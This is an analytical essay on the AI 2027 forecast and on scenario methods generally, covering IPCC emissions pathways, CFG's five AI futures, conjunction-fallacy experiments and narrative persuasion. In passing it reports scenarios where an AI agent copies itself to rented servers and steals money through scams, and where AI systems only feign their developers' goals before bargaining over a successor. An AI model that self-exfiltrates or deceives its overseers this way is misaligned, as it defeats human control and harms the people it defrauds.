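Other critics worry less about whether readers believe the story than about which futures readers come to see as possible. They use Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's concept of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared public vision of the future that science and technology should bring about. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies the concept to what AI companies write about AGI, and argues that a narrative can make one future seem natural by presenting certain actors as the ones who drive history and leaving out other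 paths. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes that everyone's life can be better than anyone's is now, he implies that whoever builds this future is acting for humanity and not just for a company.

AI 2027 describes much that its authors fear, so it is not an imaginary in quite this sense, but the point about casting still applies. OpenBrain, DeepCent, the White House and a committee with ten votes make nearly all the decisions. Congress, foreign allies, rival companies and the public object, usually too late.

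Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts: a statement by MIRI on the danger of superintelligence, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto in favour of technology, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms. They found that each text presents the future as settled unless people adopt its remedy. MIRI, for example, presents a choice between a global "off switch" and extinction. They argue that such thinking narrows the options that governments consider, and that people worried about extinction push for centralised control. The plot of AI 2027, which they did not study, fits the pattern because after one vote in October 2027, either nearly everyone dies or a small committee controls the world's most powerful AI.

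Marcus says that working with China is "never even considered" in AI 2027. He would have liked to see something like the international AI laboratory he proposed in 2017, modelled on the physics centre CERN. But the scenario does mention cooperation several times. In August 2027, American diplomats consider an arms control treaty and note that large datacentres are hard to miss. However, treaties "are viewed less favorably" than extending America's lead, and China's overtures "lead nowhere". In October, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. At OpenBrain, those who want to continue argue that a last-minute treaty is unlikely.

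AI 2027 rejects the treaty in half a sentence, without saying who views it less favorably or why. It handles nationalisation much better. In February 2027, the President decides against taking over OpenBrain because his advisers, technology industry leaders, warn him not to kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. Readers can see whose interests this advice serves and decide whether a real president would follow it.

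The authors can reply that AI 2027 is a prediction, and that forecasters who consider a treaty unlikely should leave it out of their story. They could still recommend one in Plan A without contradicting themselves, since an unlikely agreement may be worth working for. But someone who read only AI 2027 could not tell whether its authors thought a treaty was impossible, unlikely, or inconvenient for the plot.

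Plan A has a similar gap. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, an admiring reader noted that Plan A expects politicians to treat AI policy as inseparable from competition with China by 2028, whereas most politicians see these as separate issues. The reader also found no mention of the possibility that Washington takes over the AI companies, which are unpopular and which it arguably has the legal power to seize. The reader wanted Plan A to at least list such assumptions.

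Policy documents without a plot can hide assumptions just as well. None of the three texts that Oldenburg and Papyshev compared is a story. They also criticise the 2023 American executive order on AI, which used 10²⁶ computing operations as a trigger for regulation. They say this threshold assumes that more computing power means more capability and therefore more danger. They argue that the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into risk categories, assumes that regulators can identify risks in advance and that these stay the same in different settings. A story at least shows what its writers think will follow from an assumption, which a threshold does not. Oldenburg and Papyshev also admit that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. They therefore have good evidence that many kinds of text present a narrowed set of options, but not that AI 2027 has narrowed the options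 any government considers.

### What to believe and what to imagine

All three complaints are partly about readers who can't tell which claims belong only to the story. In *Scenarios as tools of the scientific imagination*, Poznic and Hillerbrand use the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction to make this distinction for climate models. In one of Walton's examples, children playing in a wood agree that every tree stump is a bear. If there are five stumps, there are five bears in the game, and a child who counts four has made a mistake. The players don't believe in the bears, but the rules of the game determine what they should imagine. Walton calls their attitude "make-believe" and the stumps "props".

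Poznic and Hillerbrand treat the IPCC's emissions scenarios as props of this kind, with the laws of physics among the rules. They compare two statements from IPCC reports. The first is that warming by 2100 is unlikely to exceed 4 °C in a scenario called RCP4.5. Scientists should make-believe that warming will stay below 4 °C, given RCP4.5, but not simply believe it, because emissions may turn out much higher than in that scenario. The second is that human activity very probably caused more than half of the warming between 1951 and 2010. Readers should believe this statement because it doesn't depend on a scenario.

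Arguably, a scientist doesn't need make-believe here, because she can simply believe that if emissions follow RCP4.5, warming will probably stay below 4 °C. In practice, the two approaches are much the same, and with either one readers need to know what is being assumed.

The table applies this test to paraphrases of six consecutive sentences from the March 2027 chapter of AI 2027. The second column lists what AI 2027 stipulates for the story, and the third lists what it asserts about the world.

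| Sentence | To imagine | To believe | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Thanks to the breakthroughs, Agent-3 is a fast and cheap superhuman coder | OpenBrain has it in March 2027 | Breakthroughs like these could produce one | Boxes on the breakthroughs and the date |
| 2. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best coders at 30 times human speed | The size of the workforce | A company could have enough computing power for this | Footnote and compute supplement |
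| 3. It keeps its engineers because they have skills needed to manage the copies | Nobody loses their job yet | AI can master coding before the rest of research | The example in sentence 4 |
| 4. Research taste has been hard to train because feedback is slow and data is scarce | It is still hard in 2027 | Slow feedback and scarce data make a skill hard to train | Footnote without a source |
| 5. Algorithmic progress is "only" four times faster because of bottlenecks | The figure of 4 | Extra coders bring diminishing returns | Footnote and takeoff supplement |
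| 6. With coding automated, OpenBrain can quickly make environments to teach research taste | OpenBrain does this | Such environments can teach it | None given at the sentence |

All six sentences read as plain reports of fact, and their grammar does not distinguish the second column from the third. In 2025, a researcher could have agreed with the reason in sentence 4 without having any opinion about OpenBrain. Sentence 6 then removes the difficulty that sentence 4 described. The later acceleration depends on sentence 6, but it is the only one of the six with no support nearby. A reader who has just agreed with sentence 4, perhaps with good reason, may not notice that sentence 6 is a much bolder claim.

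Sentence 2 shows how well the method can work. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that each superhuman coder uses the equivalent of about eight copies of Agent-3. Dividing 200,000 copies by eight gives 25,000 coders, not 50,000. The compute supplement may well reconcile the two figures, but a reader can at least see that the difference needs explaining.

AI 2027 separates the two kinds of claim to some extent. It uses "we forecast" or "our guess" in the boxes and footnotes, and "we" hardly appears in the story. But this only separates whole passages, and single sentences still mix both kinds. The IPCC names the scenario next to each result, which would be tiresome in a story.

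AI 2027 also lacks the shared rules that climate modellers have. Poznic and Hillerbrand apply their account only to results in which the IPCC has high confidence, because researchers agree on the rules for those results. The rules behind AI 2027 are its authors' own models and judgement, so a reader who thinks the multiplier in sentence 5 should be 2 has not broken any rule. Nor can its authors say that it is all make-believe, since they call the scenario their best guess and say they are aiming for predictive accuracy. The IPCC, by contrast, assigns no probabilities to its emissions scenarios.

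Poznic and Hillerbrand would probably approve of the invitation to write rival scenarios, since they argue that a scenario serves its purpose only when compared with others. Some alternatives exist, such as *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of five scenarios with ten endings from CFG, a European think tank. But readers have to notice which sentence to reject before they can write an alternative that diverges at the right point.

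Contested assumptions are hardest to assess in the political sentences. The half-sentence about treaties requires readers to imagine that American officials in August 2027 would rather extend their lead than negotiate, and to believe that real officials would do the same in such a crisis. The team's tabletop exercises may have suggested this, but the authors don't say so, and the sentence has no footnote or box. AI 2027 does provide arguments for its claims about Agent-3, so the charge of hiding assumptions there is mostly a complaint about where those arguments appear. It provides none for the claim about treaties, even though the whole race depends on it.

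## The case for several scenarios instead of one

AI 2027 dismisses a treaty with China in half a sentence, which is easy to miss. The assumption would be obvious next to a second scenario in which the two governments sign a treaty, because the plots would diverge at that point. This is the main argument for writing scenarios in sets. Policymakers who read several scenarios with different premises can see which questions are open and check whether a policy works in most of these futures or only in the one its sponsor had in mind.

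*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects planners' rules for such a set from the literature in order to automate the work. Each scenario should be plausible, consistent, relevant to the decision at hand and a challenge to what the organisation expects. "Plausible" means only that it could happen. The scenarios should also differ in structure rather than vary one base case. The two endings of AI 2027 are a poor set by that standard, because they share everything up to a committee vote.

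### How CFG built its five futures

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios along two axes. The first is speed, meaning whether automated research drives AI quickly towards autonomous, general-purpose agents or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools. The second is concentration, meaning whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. Each scenario opens with a list of assumptions and splits into two endings.

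| Scenario | One of its stated assumptions | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs out, and synthetic data is a costly, ineffective substitute | Cheap, modest AI spreads widely; or criminals exploit an open model |
| Big AI | Agents transform whole industries but still need human oversight | Europe keeps a competitor; or the American firms still operating there hold it to ransom |
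| Diplomacy | A widely publicised incident leads to international cooperation | A licensing treaty; or a pause that falls apart |
| Arms race | No government can verify what another is training | War over Taiwan; or a wary truce among three blocs |
| Take-off | AI systems take over their own development | Abundance under AI management; or loss of control |

Plateau assumes that synthetic data fails, while Take-off assumes that it works well enough for AI systems to improve themselves. By comparing the two short lists, a reader of CFG's set learns that the question is open and that a great deal depends on it. Marcus attacked AI 2027 on this point, but a reader had to know the subject already to notice that the point was open to dispute.

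The axes help readers navigate the scenarios, but CFG generated them with a technique planners call morphological analysis. According to CFG, the team began with 25 factors, kept nine and turned those into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The possible answers give 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds. The team looked at pairs and triples of answers, discarded worlds it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories, which it later revised with comments from outside experts.

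Deciding which scenarios to discard is a matter of judgement. CFG ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not make AI a national security priority without that automation. The chairman of the House committee that declared a new Cold War over AI in June 2025 might have disagreed, but CFG publishes the rule, so he could object to it.

The set is also less independent of AI 2027 than it looks. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who commented on drafts, and CFG used AI 2027's forecast of computing power as a rough ceiling for its own estimates of the largest training runs. Plateau is a real alternative to AI 2027, but Take-off tells a similar story, in which AI systems only appear to share their developers' goals and then bargain among themselves over a joint successor.

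### Limits on open models in three futures

Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Governments could ban this for models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. The policy hardly comes up in AI 2027, where the dangerous systems are stolen and never published, but it comes up often in CFG's scenarios.

In one ending of Plateau, an American company, OmniAI, publishes a capable agent in late 2027 with safeguards meant to survive tampering. A research collective breaks them in December, and uncensored copies help criminals attack shops, logistics networks and town governments. America, the European Union and China outlaw the publication of models above 10²⁶ operations in 2028, too late to recall the copies already in circulation, and small firms end up paying the makers of closed models for protection. In the other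 ending, no such model appears, and open alternatives keep prices low.

In Big AI, Washington acts in early 2027, after a wave of deepfakes and some lobbying by the leading companies, including OmniAI. The threshold is again 10²⁶, but the rule's reach differs between the two endings. In one, it restricts open releases in the United States, and Europe responds by requiring publicly funded models to be open. A European company trains a competitive system, which gives customers an alternative. In the other, the rule also stops cloud providers anywhere from hosting the training of large open models, under threat of tighter controls on chip exports. With few open alternatives left, Europe depends on a few American firms, which can threaten to leave.

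In the Diplomacy scenario, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and steals about $140,000 through scams. By 2029 America and China have agreed to keep their most capable new models from the public and to ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. The agreement makes terrorist misuse harder. But in the ending where the pause collapses, academics and foreign safety institutes can no longer study the most advanced systems and must test their ideas on older models that may be too weak to deceive anyone.

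An official who had read only the first of these stories would probably want a ban as early as possible. After reading the other two, he would have reasons to ask how far the ban reaches and whether it exempts outside researchers. He might also notice that helping small organisations with cyber defence would be worthwhile in Plateau and in Take-off, where many cannot afford it, and would do little harm in any other scenario. People say that a policy like this "holds up across futures".

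These comparisons are not experiments, because CFG's writers decided in every case what the ban would do. The two endings of Big AI also differ in more than the scope of the ban, since Europe starts a regulatory crackdown in one of them. The writers deliberately left out any world in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse. They say they did this because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because such a world is unlikely. But a ban would do the most damage for the least benefit in that world, so testing a ban against this set is slightly biased in the ban's favor, though readers can learn this from the published method.

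### Emissions scenarios as boundary objects

AI scenario sets are too new to have a track record. Climate policy has used scenario sets since 1990, when the IPCC's first assessment introduced model-based scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions.

Energy and economic modellers estimate how much the world would emit under a given combination of population, technology and policy. Climate modellers turn those emissions into temperatures and rainfall. Impact researchers use the results to estimate floods or failed harvests, and negotiators use all of it when they argue about targets. This works only if everyone means the same future, so they rely on common labels. Five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe how societies might develop. SSP3, for instance, is a world of regional rivalry, and SSP5 is one of growth driven by fossil fuels. Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) describe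 how much extra heat greenhouse gases trap by 2100, in watts per square metre. SSP5-8.5 combines SSP5 with 8.5 watts per square metre. A hydrologist can put that future into a river model without knowing anything about the energy system behind it.

Lahn regards these pathways as boundary objects in the making, because researchers built them explicitly as a framework for separate groups to work together. Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Science-policy*, apply the term to IPCC scenarios since 1990. Policymakers use the scenarios at least some of the time. One European country based its national carbon-neutral pathways on a scenario set from 2000 because the newer data was too complex, an official from that country told Pedersen's team.

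The IPCC's scenarios also pass the traffic test, because governments have changed them. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the American and Russian delegations kept climate policies out of the assumptions after the first assessment. After the second, researchers and delegates from poorer countries complained that the scenarios neglected their perspectives, and the IPCC changed the team of authors. Further criticism eventually led it to leave scenario writing to the research community. Officials have had far less influence on AI 2027. But Pedersen and colleagues think that governments weakened the scenarios' scientific credibility by having climate policies excluded. The exclusion also left users with two generations of scenarios in which no government acts on the climate, and these are easy to mistake for what will happen by default.

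A set of scenarios can hide assumptions just as a single one can, and a premise gains more authority when several scenarios share it. Lahn cites work by Silke Beck and Martin Mahony on a technology that burns plants for energy and buries the carbon dioxide. The technology's prominence in the new pathways made it look like something governments could plan around, and may have drawn attention away from other options. *Opening and closing the future* (Rickards, Ison and colleagues, 2014) argues more broadly that when governments use scenarios to prepare for climate change, political and economic interests can open up some futures and close down others.

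### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the highest of the four pathways that researchers published around 2011 as inputs for climate models. They wanted a wide range so they could see how the climate responds to very different amounts of greenhouse gas. The paper that introduced RCP8.5 called it a scenario of comparatively high emissions. The scenario's designers assumed a large population, slow technical progress, a several-fold increase in coal use by 2100, and no climate policy.

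The last assumption led people to treat RCP8.5 as a forecast. The other three pathways all included some effort to limit warming, so anyone who needed a future without climate policy used RCP8.5. Impact researchers also had another good reason to choose it, since strong warming is easier to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather. Descriptions of the pathway shifted from "no climate policy" to "business as usual" and then to "where we are heading", which turned a condition into a forecast that the designers never made. By 2021, both scientific and popular writers widely described RCP8.5 as business as usual, according to a brief from the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (PCIC, 2021).

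In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, arguing that "more-realistic baselines make for better policy". They objected to that label mainly because the world was not on course to burn as much coal as the worst case assumed.

The climate scientist Michael Mann criticised the comment the same day in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (Mann, 2020), noting its similarity to an earlier article by Hausfather. In Mann's summary, that article held that business as usual would probably bring only 3 °C of warming, rather than the 3–5 °C usually cited from past IPCC projections. Even with moderate emissions, the world could become very hot if forests and thawing soils release more carbon than expected, so a planner might want to study RCP8.5's climate without accepting its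 assumptions about coal use.

Gavin Schmidt, who runs climate models at NASA, wrote in *BAU wow wow* (2020) that he was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the last IPCC report had already suggested, but did not think this would change much of substance. He was probably right about modellers, who know RCP8.5 as a table of inputs and can ignore its nickname. But a minister who has never seen the table may have only the nickname to go on when judging how likely the scenario is.

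Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy published the fullest defence later that year, arguing that RCP8.5 closely tracked the total carbon dioxide emitted since 2005. Totals matter because the gas accumulates, and the three thought the pathway was useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Critics replied that, by the same method, two of the middle pathways in the newer set fitted near-term totals much better than its highest one. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) maintained their position in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, calling RCP8.5 "neither problematic nor misleading" in the title.

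Both sides had a reasonable point, but about different periods. The pathways lie close together in their first decades, so a good match up to 2020 is weak evidence of which one the world will follow to 2100. A company planning a warehouse for 2045 can reasonably use RCP8.5 as a stress test, but a newspaper is not justified in reporting the RCP8.5 results for 2100 as the expected future.

The newer set partly addressed these problems. The SSPs attach a social story to each level of warming, so a user of SSP5-8.5 can see that it belongs to a world of rapid, fossil-fuelled growth. Modellers also added a pathway at 7.0 watts, which gave researchers a severe but less extreme option. The IPCC's 2021 report gave the pathways no probabilities, but noted that recent energy trends had made the highest one look unlikely. The new set was more informative than a row of numbers, but also more complicated.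 Officials in the survey by Pedersen and colleagues rated it less relevant to national policy than the old one, at 3.6 out of 5 against 3.9. They answered before the 2021 report had made the new set familiar, so that gap may since have closed.

### Who supplies the probabilities

The RCP8.5 dispute does not show that one scenario would have been better than four. If modellers had published only the highest, the confusion would have been worse. But the dispute suggests that people who receive scenarios without probabilities will make up their own, based on a scenario's nickname or how often they have seen it cited.

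Suppose a town can build a $10 million flood barrier that would prevent $60 million of damage, but only in the highest of four pathways. The barrier is worth building if that pathway has more than about a 17% chance of happening. An official who treats the four pathways as equally likely puts the chance at 25% and builds it. So does an official who believes the highest pathway is business as usual. A modeller who puts the chance at 5% expects the barrier to prevent only $3 million of damage, and doesn't build it. If researchers then add three milder pathways, equal weighting lowers the chance to 14%, and the first official cancels the barrier even though the flood risk hasn't changed.

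The same thing can happen with CFG's five scenarios. Three are at the fast end of the speed axis, so a reader who weights all five equally gives fast progress a 60% chance, a figure CFG never proposed.

CFG decided against assigning likelihoods to its scenarios because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there, and feared that a ranking would turn the discussion to which was most probable. Abdelwahed and colleagues also refuse to rank their scenarios, so that familiar futures get no advantage over strange ones. Planners hope that presenting several scenarios will also keep people from anchoring on a single story, but Abdelwahed and colleagues concede that the evidence for this is mixed.

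In their own trial, the researchers gave the program six countries, which make 15 pairs, with relations as they stood on 1 January 2021, and allowed up to five events per story. Five pairs went to war in the resulting unranked set of stories, including all three that actually did by the start of 2026. A foreign ministry that planned for all five would have had a plan for each real war and two plans it did not need, which is a reasonable trade-off. But the researchers ran the trial after the wars had begun, and the set would not have helped a ministry that could prepare only one plan decide which war to plan for.

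Climate researchers have a further reason to offer several scenarios, because emissions depend on the government decisions that the scenarios are supposed to inform. If modellers announced a 70% chance of weak policy, ministers might take it as permission to keep policy weak. *Policy-relevance of emission scenarios*, an earlier preprint of the Pedersen survey, places Hausfather and Peters among several researchers who have nonetheless wanted modellers to name a most likely scenario. They worry that policymakers who don't understand the assumptions will otherwise choose a scenario arbitrarily. Opponents answer that naming a best guess would change the method from exploring a range to predicting.

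Withholding probabilities also makes it harder for readers to revise their views, which matters more for AI because the evidence arrives so fast. In Plateau, progress has flattened by late 2026 and Washington and Beijing have lost interest in an arms race. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was much closer to the Nova breach in Diplomacy, which that scenario places more than a year later. A reader should presumably now take Plateau less seriously. But CFG gave no starting probabilities, so the reader has none to revise, and the five cards on its website still look equally plausible.

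Pedersen and colleagues wrote to 278 officials who coordinate their countries' part in the UN climate talks, and received 57 replies between late 2020 and late 2021. The sample is small and overrepresents rich countries, and an official who calls a scenario relevant may never have used one. Still, 77% wanted scenarios explained more simply, and 21 of the 57 asked for more national detail. These requests are compatible, because the officials wanted fewer technical variables and more information about their own next decision. One European respondent said that everybody understood the need to phase out petrol engines, but that nobody had done the same work for gas and oil heating in homes. Others wanted to know what each measure would cost.

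Only 61% thought that involving policymakers in writing scenarios would make the scenarios more relevant, and some feared that governments unwilling to cut emissions would use the opportunity to obstruct. Anyone who plans to write AI scenarios with officials should expect the same problem.

Among officials who knew the scenarios well, those from the least developed countries thought a most likely scenario would be highly useful, while those from rich countries cared much less about having one. This makes sense if rich countries have staff who can read the assumptions and form their own view. A small ministry without modellers of its own has to get its probabilities elsewhere, so it is the most affected when scenario modellers don't provide them.

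A partial solution is to give probabilities for what readers cannot control and leave their own choices open. CFG's nine questions could be divided this way. Forecasters can estimate the probability that AI can triple the speed of AI research, and officials in Washington could use that estimate. But those officials partly decide whether America signs a binding safety agreement, so a forecast of their own behaviour would help them little. A government in Lisbon or Nairobi controls neither the technology nor America's decision, and would want probabilities for both.

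## Whether vivid detail makes a future seem more likely

Readers who have to estimate a scenario's probability themselves often go by how convincing the story feels. Adding an event to a story cannot raise the chance that the whole story comes true, but in several experiments since the 1970s, people's estimates have risen when events were added.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

The best-known of these experiments describes a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This is the conjunction fallacy, the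 mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone.

The students seem to have answered by resemblance, since Linda sounds more like a feminist than like a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a plausible cause could mislead people in the same way. They told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second cannot be more probable, but 58% chose it. In a version shown to 90 students, the survey picked two unrelated men, and the second option was that one had had a heart attack and the other was over 55. Only 29% chose it. The logic is the same in both versions, but only the first links a man's age to his own illness, and scenario narratives consist largely of causal links like this.

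In July 1982 the two psychologists studied the question at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of their 115 respondents were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The forecasters also answered a question about oil. In April, 245 students had answered a similar question about a flood.

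| Respondents | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Break in US–Soviet relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil price jumps and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America: 2.2% | Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |

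The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. All three differences were statistically significant. The forecasters judged the break more than three times as likely when it was paired with an invasion.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted himself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, notes in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that the first group also can't have taken the question to mean a break without an invasion, because nobody had mentioned an invasion to them. He then asks his readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to his predictions. So people who worry about AI knew of the problem years before AI 2027.

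But the experiment doesn't establish which group was wrong. The 0.47% estimate may have been too high, or the 0.14% estimate may have been too low because the first group hadn't thought of Poland and the scenario reminded the second group of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman explain the difference another way. In their account, people who read about both an invasion and a break in relations start by asking how likely the break would be if the invasion happened. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for the two events together. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but consider them highly misleading as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

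The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring political experts' forecasts, found a way to tell the two explanations apart. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which specialists worked through detailed stories about, for example, how Canada might hold together or break up. The possible outcomes excluded each other and covered every case, so their probabilities had to add up to 100%. After the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to more than 100%, so at least some were too high. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers whom Tetlock calls "foxes", who were otherwise his better forecasters. They could see how each story might come true, and assigned the stories too much probability overall.

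Subject expertise doesn't seem to prevent this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms, and on average 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone. Training in statistics helps in some conditions. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the mistake about Linda when they rated the two statements on a scale, compared with 82% of undergraduates. But when the two statements were part of a list of eight, doctoral students in decision science did no better than beginners. Training apparently helps when people can see that one statement includes the other. The forecasters in Istanbul couldn't see this, and neither can someone reading AI 2027 straight through, unless they stop to ask how likely the outcome is regardless of the plot.

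Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) partly replicated the effect in a preregistered study of 1,032 people, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found it for Linda but not for a second character, James, and suggest that it may depend on the context. They did not repeat the questions about Poland, oil or floods, so the study does not show how large the effect is for stories about the future.

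### Imagining an outcome

Picturing an outcome can make it seem more likely, even to people who had already thought of it. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Every student presumably knew that either man could win, so the exercise did not remind them of a neglected possibility. Some students also had to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that the outcome seemed more likely because it had become easier to imagine. He treated this as a case of the availability heuristic (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Psychologists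 also use the term "simulation heuristic" when the ease comes from imagining an event rather than remembering examples of it.

In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. Perhaps people rely less on a mental picture when they can put a forecast together game by game. If so, a reader who estimates the growth of computing power from a table should be harder to sway than one who asks whether AI will "take over". However, one experiment with students is weak evidence for this.

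Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Residents who pictured themselves enjoying cable television were also later more likely to subscribe than residents who only heard about its advantages. A vivid scenario might therefore affect a reader's decision even if the reader never estimates how likely it is.

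Imagination has less effect when an event doesn't fit what people know. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) link belief in an imagined future event to vivid imagery, ease of imagining, and how well the event fits what people know about their own lives. By that account, the later chapters of AI 2027 should be hard to believe, because nobody has lived alongside a superintelligence. They may be easier to believe because the story starts in a familiar present, with unreliable AI assistants and large datacentres, and moves forward a few months at a time.

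### Absorption in a story

Reading a story is a richer experience than imagining an election result for a minute. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied what happens when readers become absorbed in a story, which they call "transportation". They gave students a nine-page true story, adapted from a bestseller, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They then asked the students about their mental images, emotions and wandering thoughts, to measure how absorbed they had been, and about beliefs that the story implies but never states.

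In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed half thought fatal stabbings were more frequent, averaging 11.4 on an index from 2 to 16, compared with 10.3 for the less absorbed half. They were also somewhat more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. These effects are modest, but later research suggests they are real. A meta-analysis by Tukachinsky and Tokunaga (2013) found an average correlation of 0.32 between absorption and the beliefs a story promotes, so absorption accounts for about a tenth of the variation in those beliefs.

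For half of the students, the story was labelled in bold at the top as a newspaper report, and for the other half as a piece from a fiction magazine. The label did not change how absorbed they were, and it had no consistent effect on what they believed afterwards. A third could not correctly say whether they had read fact or fiction. Scenario writers often rely on such labels. The AI Futures Project calls OpenBrain fictional and has added a note about its longer medians. If AI 2027's readers are like these students, many will soon forget the note.

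A second experiment, with 69 students, tested whether absorbed readers are less critical. After reading, the students went back through the story and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed half circled about four passages each, and the less absorbed half between ten and eleven. This supports Marcus's complaint that narrative makes readers overlook weak premises, such as the sentence saying that OpenBrain simply makes environments that teach research taste.

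Green and Brock also told some students to look for words that would be too hard for a ten-year-old, hoping to keep them from getting absorbed in the plot. It worked only slightly, and several students said they had tried but got caught up in the story. Telling people to read AI 2027 critically might fail in the same way.

In these two experiments the researchers measured absorption instead of controlling it, so students who already thought malls were dangerous might have found the story more gripping. A smaller study of 50 students counts against this, because their beliefs several weeks earlier did not predict how absorbed they became. In the last experiment, with 258 students and a different story, reading instructions did reduce absorption, and beliefs also moved away from the story. Such changes may not last. In their review of the research, Green and Appel (2024) claim only that stories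 change people "at least temporarily", and an official may read a scenario months before making a decision.

None of these experiments used a story about AI, and most of the participants were students. Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by asking three groups to estimate the chance that China steals a leading American model by a given date. The first group would read nothing beforehand, the second would read the chapter of AI 2027 in which this happens, and the third would read the security supplement. If the second group gave much higher estimates than the third, the difference would come from the storytelling rather than the evidence.

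### Eight steps at 5% or 80%

Marcus compares AI 2027 with the Linda problem and tries to correct for its vividness with arithmetic. He supposes that the dark ending requires eight conditions, gives each what he considers a generous 5% chance, and treats them as independent "for simplicity". Multiplying the eight probabilities gives about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

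The multiplication is right, but the steps of a story are rarely independent. The correct rule multiplies the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened:

P(all eight) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(8, given 1 to 7)

The result depends almost entirely on the figures that go in:

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
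| 5% | About 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |

Even if Marcus is right that each condition has a 5% chance when taken separately, the chance of all eight could be far higher than his figure. If the eight conditions always occurred together or not at all, it would be 5%, which is 1.28 billion times his figure. The true probability is presumably somewhere in between, since some steps in AI 2027 clearly make others more likely. A company that has automated its coding has a better chance of speeding up its research, and a government that sees the research speed up has more reason to back the company.

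Links between steps can also lower a scenario's overall probability. If AI visibly gets out of hand, governments become more likely to intervene, and the plot of AI 2027 depends on them not intervening. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, senators discussed liability and transparency, although nothing as dramatic as Agent-4 had happened. Anyone who defends AI 2027 by rejecting Marcus's assumption that the steps are independent also has to count the links that make the scenario less likely.

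The 17% in the table supports Marcus's broader point. Readers who find each of eight steps 80% likely have no obvious place to object, and will probably finish the story thinking it is more likely than not, even though, by their own estimates, it has only about a one in six chance of coming true. They would notice this only if they multiplied the probabilities as they read, and the experiments suggest that few people do.

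Marcus's figure is also the chance of one exact story. Take the theft of Agent-2. Suppose there is a 60% chance that China steals a leading model at some point in a three-year period, with every month equally likely. The chance of a theft in a given month is then under 2%, and if half of such thefts would involve an insider, the chance of an insider theft in that month is under 1%. But the plot depends only on the theft happening, which has a 60% chance, and not on the month or the insider. Multiplying together the probabilities of every detail in a scenario makes any future look impossible, including the one that eventually happens.

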